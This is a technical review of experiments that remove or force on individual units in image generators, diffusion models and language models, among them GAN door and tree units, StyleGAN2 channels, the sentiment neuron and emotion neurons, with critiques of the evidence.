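The first was an automatic method that Bau and colleagues had proposed earlier. It computes the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that most activate each unit, then removes the units with the worst scores. The second was the researchers' own. They labelled 2,000 pictures as flawed or normal, trained a classifier on them, used it to mark the region of each picture that looked wrong, and removed the units whose activity best overlapped those regions. This applies to flaws the same IoU approach that was used for trees.

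| FID (lower is better) | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed pictures, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units removed | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units chosen by the automatic method removed | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap the flaws removed | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Normal pictures | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic method improved pictures of churches and bedrooms, but on faces it did more harm than removing random units. Choosing units by their overlap with the flaws beat random removal by 7 to 23 points in all three generators, although on faces it barely improved on the unaltered pictures. Random removal made every set of pictures worse here but had no effect in the original experiment. This may be because Tousi and colleagues removed more units, normally 20% of a layer, or around 100 of 512.

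Their examples also show that removing a flaw can depend on finding the whole group of units that produces it. Neither method removed one texture flaw from the church pictures, because several of the units that produced it were not in the top 20. The flaw disappeared when the researchers picked out 15 units for it by hand and removed them. Removing progressively more units shrank a stain in one picture, but it also degraded the trees and the church.

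*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which shares authors with *GAN Dissection*, applied the method to StyleGAN2, a later and better generator. The version that generates churches sometimes adds text resembling stock-photo watermarks. The researchers marked this text in ten pictures, found the units most correlated with the marked regions, and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 new pictures.

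| | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 64 | 26 |
| 30 text units removed | 0 | 6 |
| 60 text units removed | 0 | 4 |
| One direction of one layer's weights changed | 0 | 0 |

This is the cleanest removal in any of these studies, and the units were chosen only by their activity. But removing 60 units began to distort the rest of the picture and still left some text. The last row shows a different technique, which changes how a layer responds to one combination of its inputs. It erased all the text with little effect on anything else. So the text units do control the text, but a suitable combination of units controls it more precisely.

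StyleGAN2 adjusts its filters for every picture, which also makes it hard to find a fixed set of units. Tousi and colleagues could not easily identify flaw units that held for all pictures, so they scored the units separately for each one. The correction then lowered the FID only from 117.91 to 113.08, on 100 pictures. But the same design gives the best evidence for single units, because it has a separate setting for each channel. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found many channels whose setting controls one localized visual attribute. They adjusted the channels instead of removing them, so the finding doesn't show that the attribute depends on one channel alone.

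In some generators, a unit's role depends on the kind of picture the user asks for. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) examined a 1,024-unit layer in each of two GANs that take a category as an additional input. Across 20 categories, the best-matching concept changed for 562 units (55%) in one network and 663 (65%) in the other. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a unit can't match beds in a category that has no beds. But a label like "the tree unit" is reliable only in a generator that makes one kind of scene, as the church generator does.

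### Diffusion models

Most text-to-image systems are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by a written prompt. Researchers have run many experiments to delete concepts from these models, such as nudity or a living artist's style, but few of the experiments silence whole units without making other changes.

*ConceptPrune* (2024) reports that neurons in the image generator Stable Diffusion often specialize in particular concepts, and that pruning them permanently removes the concept. According to a later overview in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), however, the method scores and prunes individual weights rather than whole neurons. This is a finer intervention than ablating a unit, because a unit that loses some of its weights can still work through the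 others.

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, set whole neurons to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose neurons by their estimated influence on how well the picture fits the prompt. Removing 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" took away the painter's style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. The model could still draw dogs after they removed all 14 neurons for "Dog". They conclude that some neurons serve several concepts and that information about dogs is spread across the network.

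How specific a removal is may depend on which part of the model the units are in. Their neurons were in the cross-attention layers, which use the text of the prompt to guide the image. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) removed parameters from different parts of Stable Diffusion and found that, outside the feed-forward layers, removing the parameters for one concept also affected other concepts. Within the feed-forward layers, the model got worse at other concepts only after it had almost completely lost the target concept. If whole units behave like parameters, removing units from the feed-forward layers should be more specific than removing them from cross-attention.

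Newer diffusion models also contain channels that affect the whole picture. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) zeroed small groups of channels in five recent models, including versions of FLUX and Qwen-Image. Removing the channels with the most extreme activity ruined the whole picture, while removing the same number of channels ranked low on this measure had little effect. A researcher who removes "dog channels" from such a model would need to compare the effect with that of removing equally active channels, because a random set will usually miss the few that the whole picture depends on.

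## Forcing units on in image generators

Removing 20 tree units erased about half of the trees in a church generator's pictures. Experimenters test whether activating such a set is enough to produce an object by forcing the units on at a place where the object is missing.

### Adding doors to churches

Bau and colleagues ran the best-known test on church generators of the same kind. They took 20 units in layer4 associated with doors, set them to a high value at one position of the 8 by 8 grid, and ran the remaining layers to produce the image. This intervention changes only 20 of the layer's 32,768 outputs (512 units × 64 positions), or 0.06%.

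The 2018 and 2020 studies chose the units and the high value differently. In 2018, Bau and colleagues used the 20 units that their search had found to have the largest causal effect on doors. As in that search, each unit's high value was its average activity across positions, weighted by the fraction of each position that a door covered. Suppose a unit's activity is 8 at a position half covered by a door, 4 at a position one-quarter covered, and 2 at a position with no door. Its high value is then (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 4) / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 6.7.

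In 2020, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors and set each one to its 99th-percentile activation. They computed that percentile over all positions in many pictures, including positions without doors.

As with the trees, only choosing units by IoU tests whether selectivity reveals what units do. The 2018 search looked for units that produce doors when forced on, so its success shows only that some set of 20 units can produce doors this way.

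Both studies set each unit to a level it also reaches in normal operation. The combination may still be abnormal, because 20 door units are probably never all highly active in the middle of the sky.

### Where the doors appear

Bau and colleagues tried the 2020 intervention at all 640,000 positions in 10,000 generated churches and used the segmentation program to count new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but nearly impossible to add to trees or the sky. The pattern was the same in the 2018 experiment, where doors were also easy to add to brick walls.

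Forcing the same 20 values produces different doors in different scenes. In the 2018 examples, each new door had an orientation, size, material and style that suited its building. In one picture, the intervention enlarged an existing door. The door units therefore help determine whether there is a door at a given place, while what it looks like depends on the rest of the scene.

The 2020 article doesn't compare these results with the effect of forcing 20 random units to their own high levels. A general disturbance seems unlikely to draw a well-proportioned door in the right style, so this control probably wouldn't change the main conclusion. But it would show how many of the new "door" pixels come from the program mislabeling a disturbed patch of wall.

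The program could also exaggerate the effect of context. It was trained on real photographs, in which doors are set into walls, so it might fail to recognize a door floating in the sky. In the published example of a failed insertion, on a tree, a human viewer can't see a new door either. Better evidence comes from measurements inside the generator, which don't use the program's labels.

### Following the change through the layers

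Bau and colleagues (2018) forced the door units on at a sample of positions in layer4 and recorded how much every later layer changed. They divided the change in each channel by the channel's usual size, then averaged over channels. For example, if two channels have usual sizes of 2 and 10 and both change by 0.5, the normalized changes are 0.25 and 0.05, which average to 0.15.

The small change in layer4 grew in later layers and peaked at layer12. By layer14, it was larger when the experimenters had tried to add the door near a building than near trees or sky. The generator's own activity therefore depends on context, so the segmentation program can't be the whole explanation.

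Bau and colleagues describe the later layers as able to "veto" a door. They leave open how this happens, and the measurements fit at least two mechanisms. Let *d* be 1 where the door units are on, *w* be 1 where there is a wall, and *s* be 1 where there is sky, with each of them 0 elsewhere. A later unit could draw the door according to either of these rules:

missing support: ReLU(*d* + *w* − 1)

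suppression: ReLU(*d* − *s*)

With the door units on, both rules give 1 on a wall and 0 in the sky. Under the first rule, the later unit turns on only when it receives signals from both the door units and the wall units, and in the sky it receives only the door signal. Under the second rule, the sky units cancel the door signal.

Further interventions could distinguish the two rules. Forcing wall units on in the sky together with the door units should produce a door only under the first rule, while removing the sky units instead should produce one only under the second. A real generator may combine both rules, but these experiments would show which one matters more at a given place.

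Either way, forcing the door units on produces a door only when the rest of the layer is in a suitable state. The units are therefore sufficient only in a weak sense, which is probably what to expect from a network that generates coherent scenes.

### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues built a painting tool that uses the same interventions. The user picks a concept, such as "tree" or "dome", and brushes over part of a generated picture. In the brushed area, the tool turns on the 20 units that best match the concept, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. In one example, a user paints a dome over a church's steeple, and the generator replaces the steeple with a dome that fits the building.

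The tool shows that the method works for concepts other than doors, but it always uses 20 units per concept, so it doesn't show what one unit can do.

### Single channels in StyleGAN2

Wu and colleagues tested single channels in StyleGAN2. This generator converts its random input into 512 intermediate numbers and uses them to compute a setting for each channel. The setting strengthens or weakens the channel in that picture. Changing one setting therefore turns one unit up or down over the whole picture, whereas the door experiment forced several units on in one place.

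A face generator that produces pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 settings. Wu and colleagues found that none of the 3,040 settings in the layers that convert feature maps into colours had a localized effect, and they concentrated on the other 6,048.

They looked for useful channels in two ways. The first was to find those that affect only one part of the picture. For each of 1,000 pictures, they computed how much every region would change if a channel's setting changed very slightly, and compared the most affected area with the regions marked by a segmentation program. They counted a channel as locally active if the same region was the most affected in most pictures, and at least twice as often as any other region.

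| Generator | Channels tested | Locally active | Most common region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | Clothes |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | Windows |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | Beds |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers, as were the object units in the Progressive GANs.

A channel with a local effect does not always control something meaningful. For the face generator, Wu and colleagues examined the ten most localized channels in each of nine regions and judged that 62 of the 90 did. With the top 20 in each region, the count was 103 of 180. These counts rest on the researchers' subjective judgments of their own method. Some of the meaningful channels are very specific. Among four channels for the ear, separate ones control its shape, whether it is visible, and whether it has an earring.

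### From attribute to channel

The second method started from an attribute, such as grey hair. Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 generated faces that a classifier rated as strongly showing the attribute, and ranked each channel by how consistently its setting in those faces differed from its usual value:

relevance = |mean difference| / standard deviation of the differences

Each difference is measured in units of the setting's normal spread. If a channel's setting in grey-haired faces averages 2 units above normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the channel's relevance is 4. With a standard deviation of 2, its relevance would be only 1.

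They then changed the settings of the 30 top-ranked channels one at a time. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute without obviously changing anything else. For 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did this.

This result bears directly on the dispute over selectivity, because the ranking uses only the association between a channel's setting and an attribute. For 14 of 26 attributes, the channel most strongly associated with the attribute, out of about 6,000, also controlled it. Association was therefore a good but far from perfect guide to a channel's effect.

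The method also works with few examples. In a test on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 pictures were enough to put a correct channel in the top five more than 92% of the time when the search was limited to channels active in the relevant part of the face.

The other ten attributes, including "young", had no clean control among the channels examined. Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, all related to age, so making a face look younger requires changing several channels. Arched and bushy eyebrows are also among the ten, but the first method had already found a channel for each. Counting both methods, 18 of the 26 attributes have a single-channel control.

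Even among the successes, channels and attributes do not generally match one to one. The same channel controls both black and blond hair, presumably by making hair darker or lighter. Glasses have four channels. If each can add glasses by itself, perhaps none of them is necessary.

### How clean the single-channel changes are

To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues changed a picture until a classifier's score for the target attribute moved by a chosen amount, then recorded how far the scores for the other attributes moved. They call the average of these other changes, in standard deviations, the mean attribute dependency. If adding grey hair shifts three other scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, the mean attribute dependency is 0.2.

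Changing a single channel had smaller side effects than two earlier methods, GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, which change many channels at once. This was true for all three attributes tested (gender, grey hair and lipstick) at every strength of change. Adding lipstick with InterFaceGAN sometimes made the face look like a different person, while changing the single channel appeared to affect only the lips.

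The comparison has two limitations. First, the classifiers confuse related attributes. The lipstick classifier, for example, can miss lipstick on a man's face, so Wu and colleagues relied on changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves. Second, they tested only favourable pictures. They chose pictures in which the target attribute was weak but left out the quarter where it was weakest, because changes to those were less likely to look realistic. They also used only pictures for which they could find a suitable strength with all three methods. The comparison therefore measures how cleanly the channels work in these pictures and doesn't show how often they work in general. As with doors, a channel's effect may depend on activity in the rest of the network.

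Another comparison suggests that individual channels are special. Wu and colleagues scored how far each attribute depends on a single number, using a statistical model that predicts attributes from the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the channel settings scored 0.87 and the 512 intermediate numbers scored 0.57. Each intermediate number influences the settings of whole layers, so this is a little like comparing units with blends of units. However, the network learned these blends, while Zhou and colleagues used random ones in classifiers.

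Forcing on a single unit can change a recognizable feature of a picture. Most of the changes are to attributes of an existing face, car or bed, but a few add an object, such as glasses or earrings.

### Concept neurons in diffusion models

Equivalent experiments are much harder to find in diffusion models. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes network dissection on diffusion models as unexplored. Many papers report "concept neurons" in these models, but the term often refers to something other than a unit.

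*Cones* (2023) defines a concept neuron as a single parameter in an attention layer, not a whole unit. The paper finds a small cluster of these parameters for a subject and changes their values, and the model can then draw that subject in different scenes depending on the prompt. Combining the clusters for several subjects puts all of them in the picture. One version switches the parameters off without training. This shows that a small change to the model can be enough to add a subject, but it is not evidence that activating a unit does so.

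Later work often uses "concept neuron" in this sense. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) defines it as a parameter that, when altered, measurably changes how well the picture matches the concept. It describes concepts as distributed over the weight matrices of the cross-attention layers, so it represents each concept by a profile over many weights. Liao (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, also selects neurons closely related to a concept, but then retrains them to teach the model new concepts. Retraining changes what a neuron does, so the method's success can't show what the original neuron was sufficient to produce.

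The set of concept neurons may not be stable. When Mansi and colleagues retrained a model to forget a concept, they found that the set changed after every step. This is not surprising, since the training was designed to disrupt that concept, but it means a list of neurons made before retraining soon goes out of date.

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer test of ordinary neurons in SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four denoising steps. The researchers ran the model twice from the same random noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. A segmentation program located the animal in each picture. The researchers then added some of the internal activity from the pig's location to the run generating the bunny, and subtracted some of the bunny's activity.

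They transferred three kinds of activity:

- neurons, of which each of the four blocks studied has 51,200;
- features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a block's output as a sum of a few patterns from a list of 5,120;
- the block's whole output at the chosen location.

The test covered 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, including adding an object, changing a colour and changing the style. It measured how well each resulting picture matched the new prompt and how different it looked from the original. A good intervention improves the match without changing much else.

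The learned features allowed finer control than either neurons or whole outputs. This is some evidence that neurons aren't the best units for controlling a diffusion model, but the comparison isn't quite equal, because the features describe a block's complete output, including what its attention layers contribute, while the neurons come only from its fully connected layers. The experiment also measured how well sets of neurons transfer a visual change, and a set can do this poorly even if a few of its neurons have strong and specific effects.

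*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that concepts depend more on the direction of a neuron's weights than on their size, which gives another reason why turning neurons up or down may be less effective here. The direction determines the combination of inputs that the neuron responds to. Applying one small rotation to a whole layer, which changes directions but not sizes, clearly altered the cats that the model generated. Rotating each neuron independently badly damaged the pictures. The paper calls this a toy experiment, and it changed only cross-attention weights, so the result may not apply to the rest of the model.

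*Finding NeMo* (2024) looks for neurons that cause a diffusion model to reproduce memorized training images. Switching off a small number of them often stops exact copies, and the method finds them in 14.2 seconds on average. For some prompts, memorization is spread over many neurons in several layers, and switching off even a substantial number doesn't prevent copying. These experiments test whether the neurons are necessary, not whether activating them would produce the memorized image.

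### Learned features in place of units

The closest successor to the painting tool is an application by Surkov and colleagues that uses learned features. The user marks part of a picture and adds or subtracts a feature there while the model generates the image. The features also work in the slower SDXL model without further training. But adding one feature changes many of the numbers in a block's output, so it is more like activating a blend of units than a single unit.

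He, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *A Single Neuron Works* that they can block harmful content by manipulating one neuron. That neuron is part of a sparse autoencoder they trained on the model's representation of the prompt, so it is not a unit of the image generator.

According to *SAEmnesia*, a sparse autoencoder trained on a diffusion model usually spreads each concept across many features, which makes it hard to remove. The paper's method gives each concept a single feature by labelling concepts during the autoencoder's training and forcing a one-to-one match.

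## The sentiment unit in a character-level language model

In 2017, before any of the image-generator studies, Radford and colleagues found that holding one unit of a text generator at a fixed value changed whether it wrote favourable or hostile product reviews. The network had been trained only to predict text, without labels marking reviews as favourable or hostile.

### The network

The network is a single-layer multiplicative LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that updates each of its 4,096 units by the same rule:

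new value = *f* × old value + *i* × candidate

The network recomputes *f*, *i* and the candidate for each character, and *f* and *i* are always between 0 and 1. If a unit's value is 0.8, *f* is 1, *i* is 0.1 and the candidate is −1, the new value is 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.7. When *f* stays close to 1 and *i* close to 0, the unit keeps its value over many characters. In the multiplicative version, each possible character also has its own rule for how the hidden state affects the next step.

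Radford and colleagues trained the network on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors. The trained network scored 1.12 bits per byte, which means it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46%.

### How an L1 penalty exposed the unit

To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran reviews with known sentiment through it. They took the 4,096 values at the end of each review, squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1, and trained a logistic regression to classify the review as positive or negative. This classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Its training minimized

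prediction error + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₄₀₉₆|)

The second term, the L1 penalty, pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero, so the remaining units are easy to inspect. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself.

On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, this unit's final values form two clearly separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on the unit classifies 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that uses all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

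An L1 penalty tends to concentrate a classifier's weight on one unit even when others carry the same information, so a large weight on one unit doesn't show that only that unit encodes sentiment. Suppose unit A carries a sentiment signal, unit B carries the same signal at half the strength, and the classifier needs a total contribution of twice A's signal. A weight of 2 on A provides this with a penalty of 2λ, while a weight of 4 on B provides it with a penalty of 4λ. The penalty is therefore lowest when B has a weight of zero. But if someone deletes A and retrains the classifier, a weight of 4 on B gives the same predictions.

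The unit's value changes as the network processes text. OpenAI's examples show large shifts at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of sentences, even when the last few words are neutral. Radford and colleagues describe the value as a running estimate of local sentiment, so its final value may reflect the end of a review more than the whole.

### Holding the unit at +1 or −1

To test causation, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The other 4,095 units updated as usual.

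The paper includes five random samples generated with the unit set to +1 and five with it set to −1. At +1, one review describes a hammock as the best ever and another recommends a pair of trousers. A third, about a newsletter, makes little sense but includes the words "Great stuff". The samples at −1 are complaints about a blank package, a poor fit and a broken product.

The negative samples are less consistent than the positive ones. Three of the five open with praise, including "Great little item" and "great product but no seller", before turning to complaints. Radford and colleagues suggest this reflects the training data, which contain more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

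Suppose, for example, that the unclamped network opens reviews with praise five times as often as with a complaint. If holding the unit at −1 divides the odds of praise by ten, from 5:1 to 1:2, the unit has a strong effect, but a third of the reviews would still open with praise because of the network's original bias.

The paper doesn't report how many of the generated reviews match the setting, and it includes no samples from the unclamped network or with a different unit clamped. The two groups of samples differ clearly enough to make an effect very likely, but ten samples are too few to show how large or reliable it is. OpenAI's announcement calls the unit "a direct dial" for sentiment, but the published evidence doesn't establish this, especially since the samples cover only the two extreme settings.

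### How strong is the control?

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect while studying how easily someone could flood a website with fake reviews. They had several language models write 20 new reviews from each of 2,000 real ones, half from Amazon and half from Yelp. A separate classifier, BERT, which was about 96% accurate on real reviews, then judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

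Two of their systems used the same kind of LSTM as Radford and colleagues. One ran normally, and the other held the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 to match the original review.

| Reviews that kept the original sentiment | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Unit left alone | 63.2% ± 0.7 | 71.0% ± 1.3 |
| Unit held at +1 or −1 | 70.7% ± 1.3 | 70.1% ± 1.2 |

The ranges are standard errors. If the two results for Amazon are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.7² + 1.3²), about 1.5 points. The gain of 7.5 points is five times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference on Yelp is half its standard error, so it is not evidence of an effect in either direction.

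These figures suggest much weaker control than the printed samples do. Even on Amazon, BERT classified almost 30% of the reviews as having the wrong sentiment. Some of these may be BERT's errors, since a clumsy machine-written review that praises a product and then complains about it is hard to classify.

The network had also already processed a review with the desired sentiment, so the unit may have been close to the desired value before clamping, which would leave less for clamping to change. This could explain the result on Yelp, because Adelani and colleagues found that the unclamped network was very good at restaurant reviews but often lost the context of other kinds of reviews. A harder test would start from a positive review and hold the unit at −1, so that the unit and the earlier text favor opposite sentiments.

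A musical version of the experiment used many more units. In *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, Ferreira and Whitehead (2019) trained the same kind of network, also with 4,096 units, on piano arrangements of video game soundtracks. They wrote each piece as a sequence of symbols for pitch, duration, loudness and tempo. Listeners had labelled 95 of the pieces for emotion, and an L1-penalized classifier trained on phrases from those pieces kept 161 units. The researchers adjusted all 161 to control the music. In a user study, listeners agreed that the three pieces meant to be positive were positive, but found the three meant to be negative ambiguous. The study is small, but it suggests the method doesn't always find a single dominant unit.

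### The challenge from Donnelly and Roegiest

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked whether a sentiment classifier needs the sentiment unit. Using the original network's published weights, they trained separate classifiers on all 4,096 units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They tested the classifiers on IMDB, two sets of short reviews (MR and CR), and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of single sentences from film reviews.

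| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit never lowers accuracy by as much as one percentage point on any data set, and on SST accuracy rises by 0.11 points. The SST test set has fewer than 2,000 sentences, so that rise amounts to about two sentences and is weak evidence for the claim that the unit can hinder a classifier.

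The last row qualifies the original claim that the unit holds nearly all of the information. Using the unit alone lowers accuracy by 0.82 points on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues made their comparison, but by at least 3 points on the three sets of short reviews. On SST, the error rate rises from 8.24% to 11.48%, which is 39% more mistakes.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 units picked at random. Most scored higher than the sentiment unit, whose score was near the bottom of their range. A random set of 100 units has a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment unit, so almost none of these classifiers used it.

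A set of 100 units can match the sentiment unit even if each is only weakly selective, because weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose each unit's average differs between positive and negative reviews by a quarter of its standard deviation. One such unit gives about 55% accuracy. If 100 of them vary independently, the classifier's separation grows by a factor of √100 = 10, which gives about 89%. Real units aren't independent, so this calculation is only illustrative. Matching the sentiment unit with 100 others doesn't show that any of them is strongly selective, but it is still a good objection to the claim that nearly all of the information is in one unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a few other units that individually rival the sentiment unit.

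### What deleting the unit tested

These deletions left the language model unchanged. Donnelly and Roegiest ran the full network on each review and removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input. They then trained a new classifier, which could learn to rely on the remaining units. The ablations in image classifiers involved no such retraining.

The remaining units may have got some of their information from the sentiment unit, since every unit's value can influence the others at the next character. Testing whether the rest of the network can track sentiment without that unit would require holding it at a neutral value while the network reads, and then training the classifier.

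Their experiment shows that sentiment information is redundant, in that a new classifier can read it from many different sets of units. It doesn't test how the network uses the sentiment unit to generate text. If the network's fixed output weights give this unit a lot of influence, clamping it will change the text regardless of what another classifier could learn from the other units. The clamping result therefore stands, but it shows only that the unit can steer the text. Neither study tests whether the network needs the unit to generate consistently positive or negative reviews.

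Donnelly and Roegiest strengthen part of the original finding by showing that the unit is not an accident of one training run. They trained a new copy of the network and again found a unit that strongly predicts sentiment, and they report that NVIDIA did too. In both new copies the unit has the opposite sign, with high values for negative reviews. This difference is trivial, because reversing a unit's sign and adjusting the weights around it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

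They also confirmed that the end of a text has too much influence on the classifier's predictions. Adding the word "Wonderful" to every SST sentence reduced the accuracy of the all-unit classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. Averaging each unit's values over the whole text, instead of using only its final value, kept accuracy at about 89% in both cases. Adding one word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten brought accuracy close to chance.

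### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

Radford and colleagues could not explain why sentiment ended up in a single unit. One possibility they suggested is that the LSTM's update rule makes this more likely, because the network multiplies each unit's stored value separately. A rotation that mixed the units would not commute with this rule, so the rule treats single units differently from mixtures of them.

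This doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream, the vector of numbers that it keeps for each token and that every layer reads and adds to. Rotating this vector can leave the model's behavior unchanged if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match, so there is little reason to expect a concept to occupy a single entry.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked instead for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the entries. They read a token's sentiment by multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the products. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and entries of 2 and 1 give 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A sentiment unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, but the directions they found spread their weight over many entries.

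They found the directions from short template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", using several methods. Most methods used only the model's activity, for example by subtracting the average activity for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. Another, distributed alignment search, adjusted the direction to maximize its effect on the model's output.

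To test the directions, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and copied only the component along the direction from one text to the other. They then counted how often this reversed the model's preference between positive and negative answers. These are the results for Pythia-1.4b, a small open language model, at the best layer for each method:

| Direction chosen by | Template reviews reversed | SST reviews reversed |
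|---|---|---|
| Effect on the output | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference between averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression on activity | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random choice | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction found from activity alone has a real effect, but on natural text that effect is only about a third as large as that of the direction chosen for its effect. The stronger direction was fitted to the template sentences and not to SST, so its success on SST isn't a result of fitting to the test data.

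Tigges and colleagues took SST reviews that the larger Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and replaced the component along the sentiment direction with its average, at every token and in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds a test on full-length IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell to 57%.

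This is much stronger evidence of necessity than Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions could provide, because the model itself had to produce the answer without the removed component. However, the removed direction was chosen for its effect, so the test doesn't show that a direction chosen by its activity is equally necessary.

Much of the relevant information is stored at tokens that have no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on SST to 82%, which is nearly half of the drop caused by removing it at every token. This resembles the LSTM unit's large updates at the ends of sentences.

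Tigges and colleagues also steered generated text. They had GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, continue an enthusiastic film review while they added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more negative and remained fairly coherent. This is a harder test than the one with fake reviews because the intervention worked against the earlier text. The researchers are cautious about the result because large additions can push the model into states it never normally reaches.

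Small groups of neurons can also steer sentiment in a transformer. *LM-Debugger* (2022) describes a tool for switching on neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward layers. The researchers searched for neurons whose output promotes words such as "terrible" and "boring", or "superb" and "delicious", and expanded each search to a group of five or six. In all of the published examples, switching on a group gave the continuations of Yelp reviews the intended sentiment. The continuations were at most ten tokens long, and the evidence is again a set of examples rather than a score. But it shows that sentiment can be described both as a direction in the residual stream and as units in the feed-forward layers, since each active neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream.

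### Emotion neurons

Researchers have recently looked for neurons that respond to particular emotions rather than to a single scale from negative to positive. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 on about 294,000 synthetic dialogues, each expressing one of six emotions.

For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on each emotion and divided by the total over all six, which gives shares *p* that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

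entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*₆ log *p*₆)

A neuron active on only one emotion has an entropy of 0, and a neuron equally active on all six has the highest possible entropy. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so the selection depended only on activity.

The results differed greatly between emotions. In the smaller model, removing the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgusted dialogues from 96.11% to 37.22%. Removing the happiness neurons had almost no effect on happy dialogues, and removing the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on angry ones. In the larger model, removing the disgust neurons hardly changed accuracy on disgust, but removing the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%.

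Lee and colleagues attribute the harmless removals to other neurons that compensate. A removal may also change which label the model prefers. If it makes the model answer "anger" more often, accuracy on angry dialogues will rise even if the model has become worse at distinguishing anger from disgust. The anger and disgust groups also overlap by about 48% in the smaller model, so removing either group removes many of the same neurons.

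These groups are large, with 1,598 disgust neurons in the smaller model, so the result is weak evidence about any one neuron. Lee and colleagues tested whether the model recognizes an emotion, but did not test whether forcing the neurons on would make it express one.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, report that ordinary masking can have counterintuitive effects, which makes it hard to verify what emotion neurons do. They propose an adaptive form of masking and also look for neurons that respond to rhetoric. Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, found that a few neurons in a multilingual model vary sharply with sadness, while joy is spread over many. They removed no neurons, so their evidence is only about selectivity.

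Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) extend the idea to speech in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. They compared four ways of selecting neurons in three models that process sound, and report emotion-specific effects when they intervened on the selected neurons. For generated text, the closest recent successor to the clamping experiment is *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025), which adjusts whole circuits of connected components to make a model's replies express a chosen emotion.

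## Other causally tested neurons in language models

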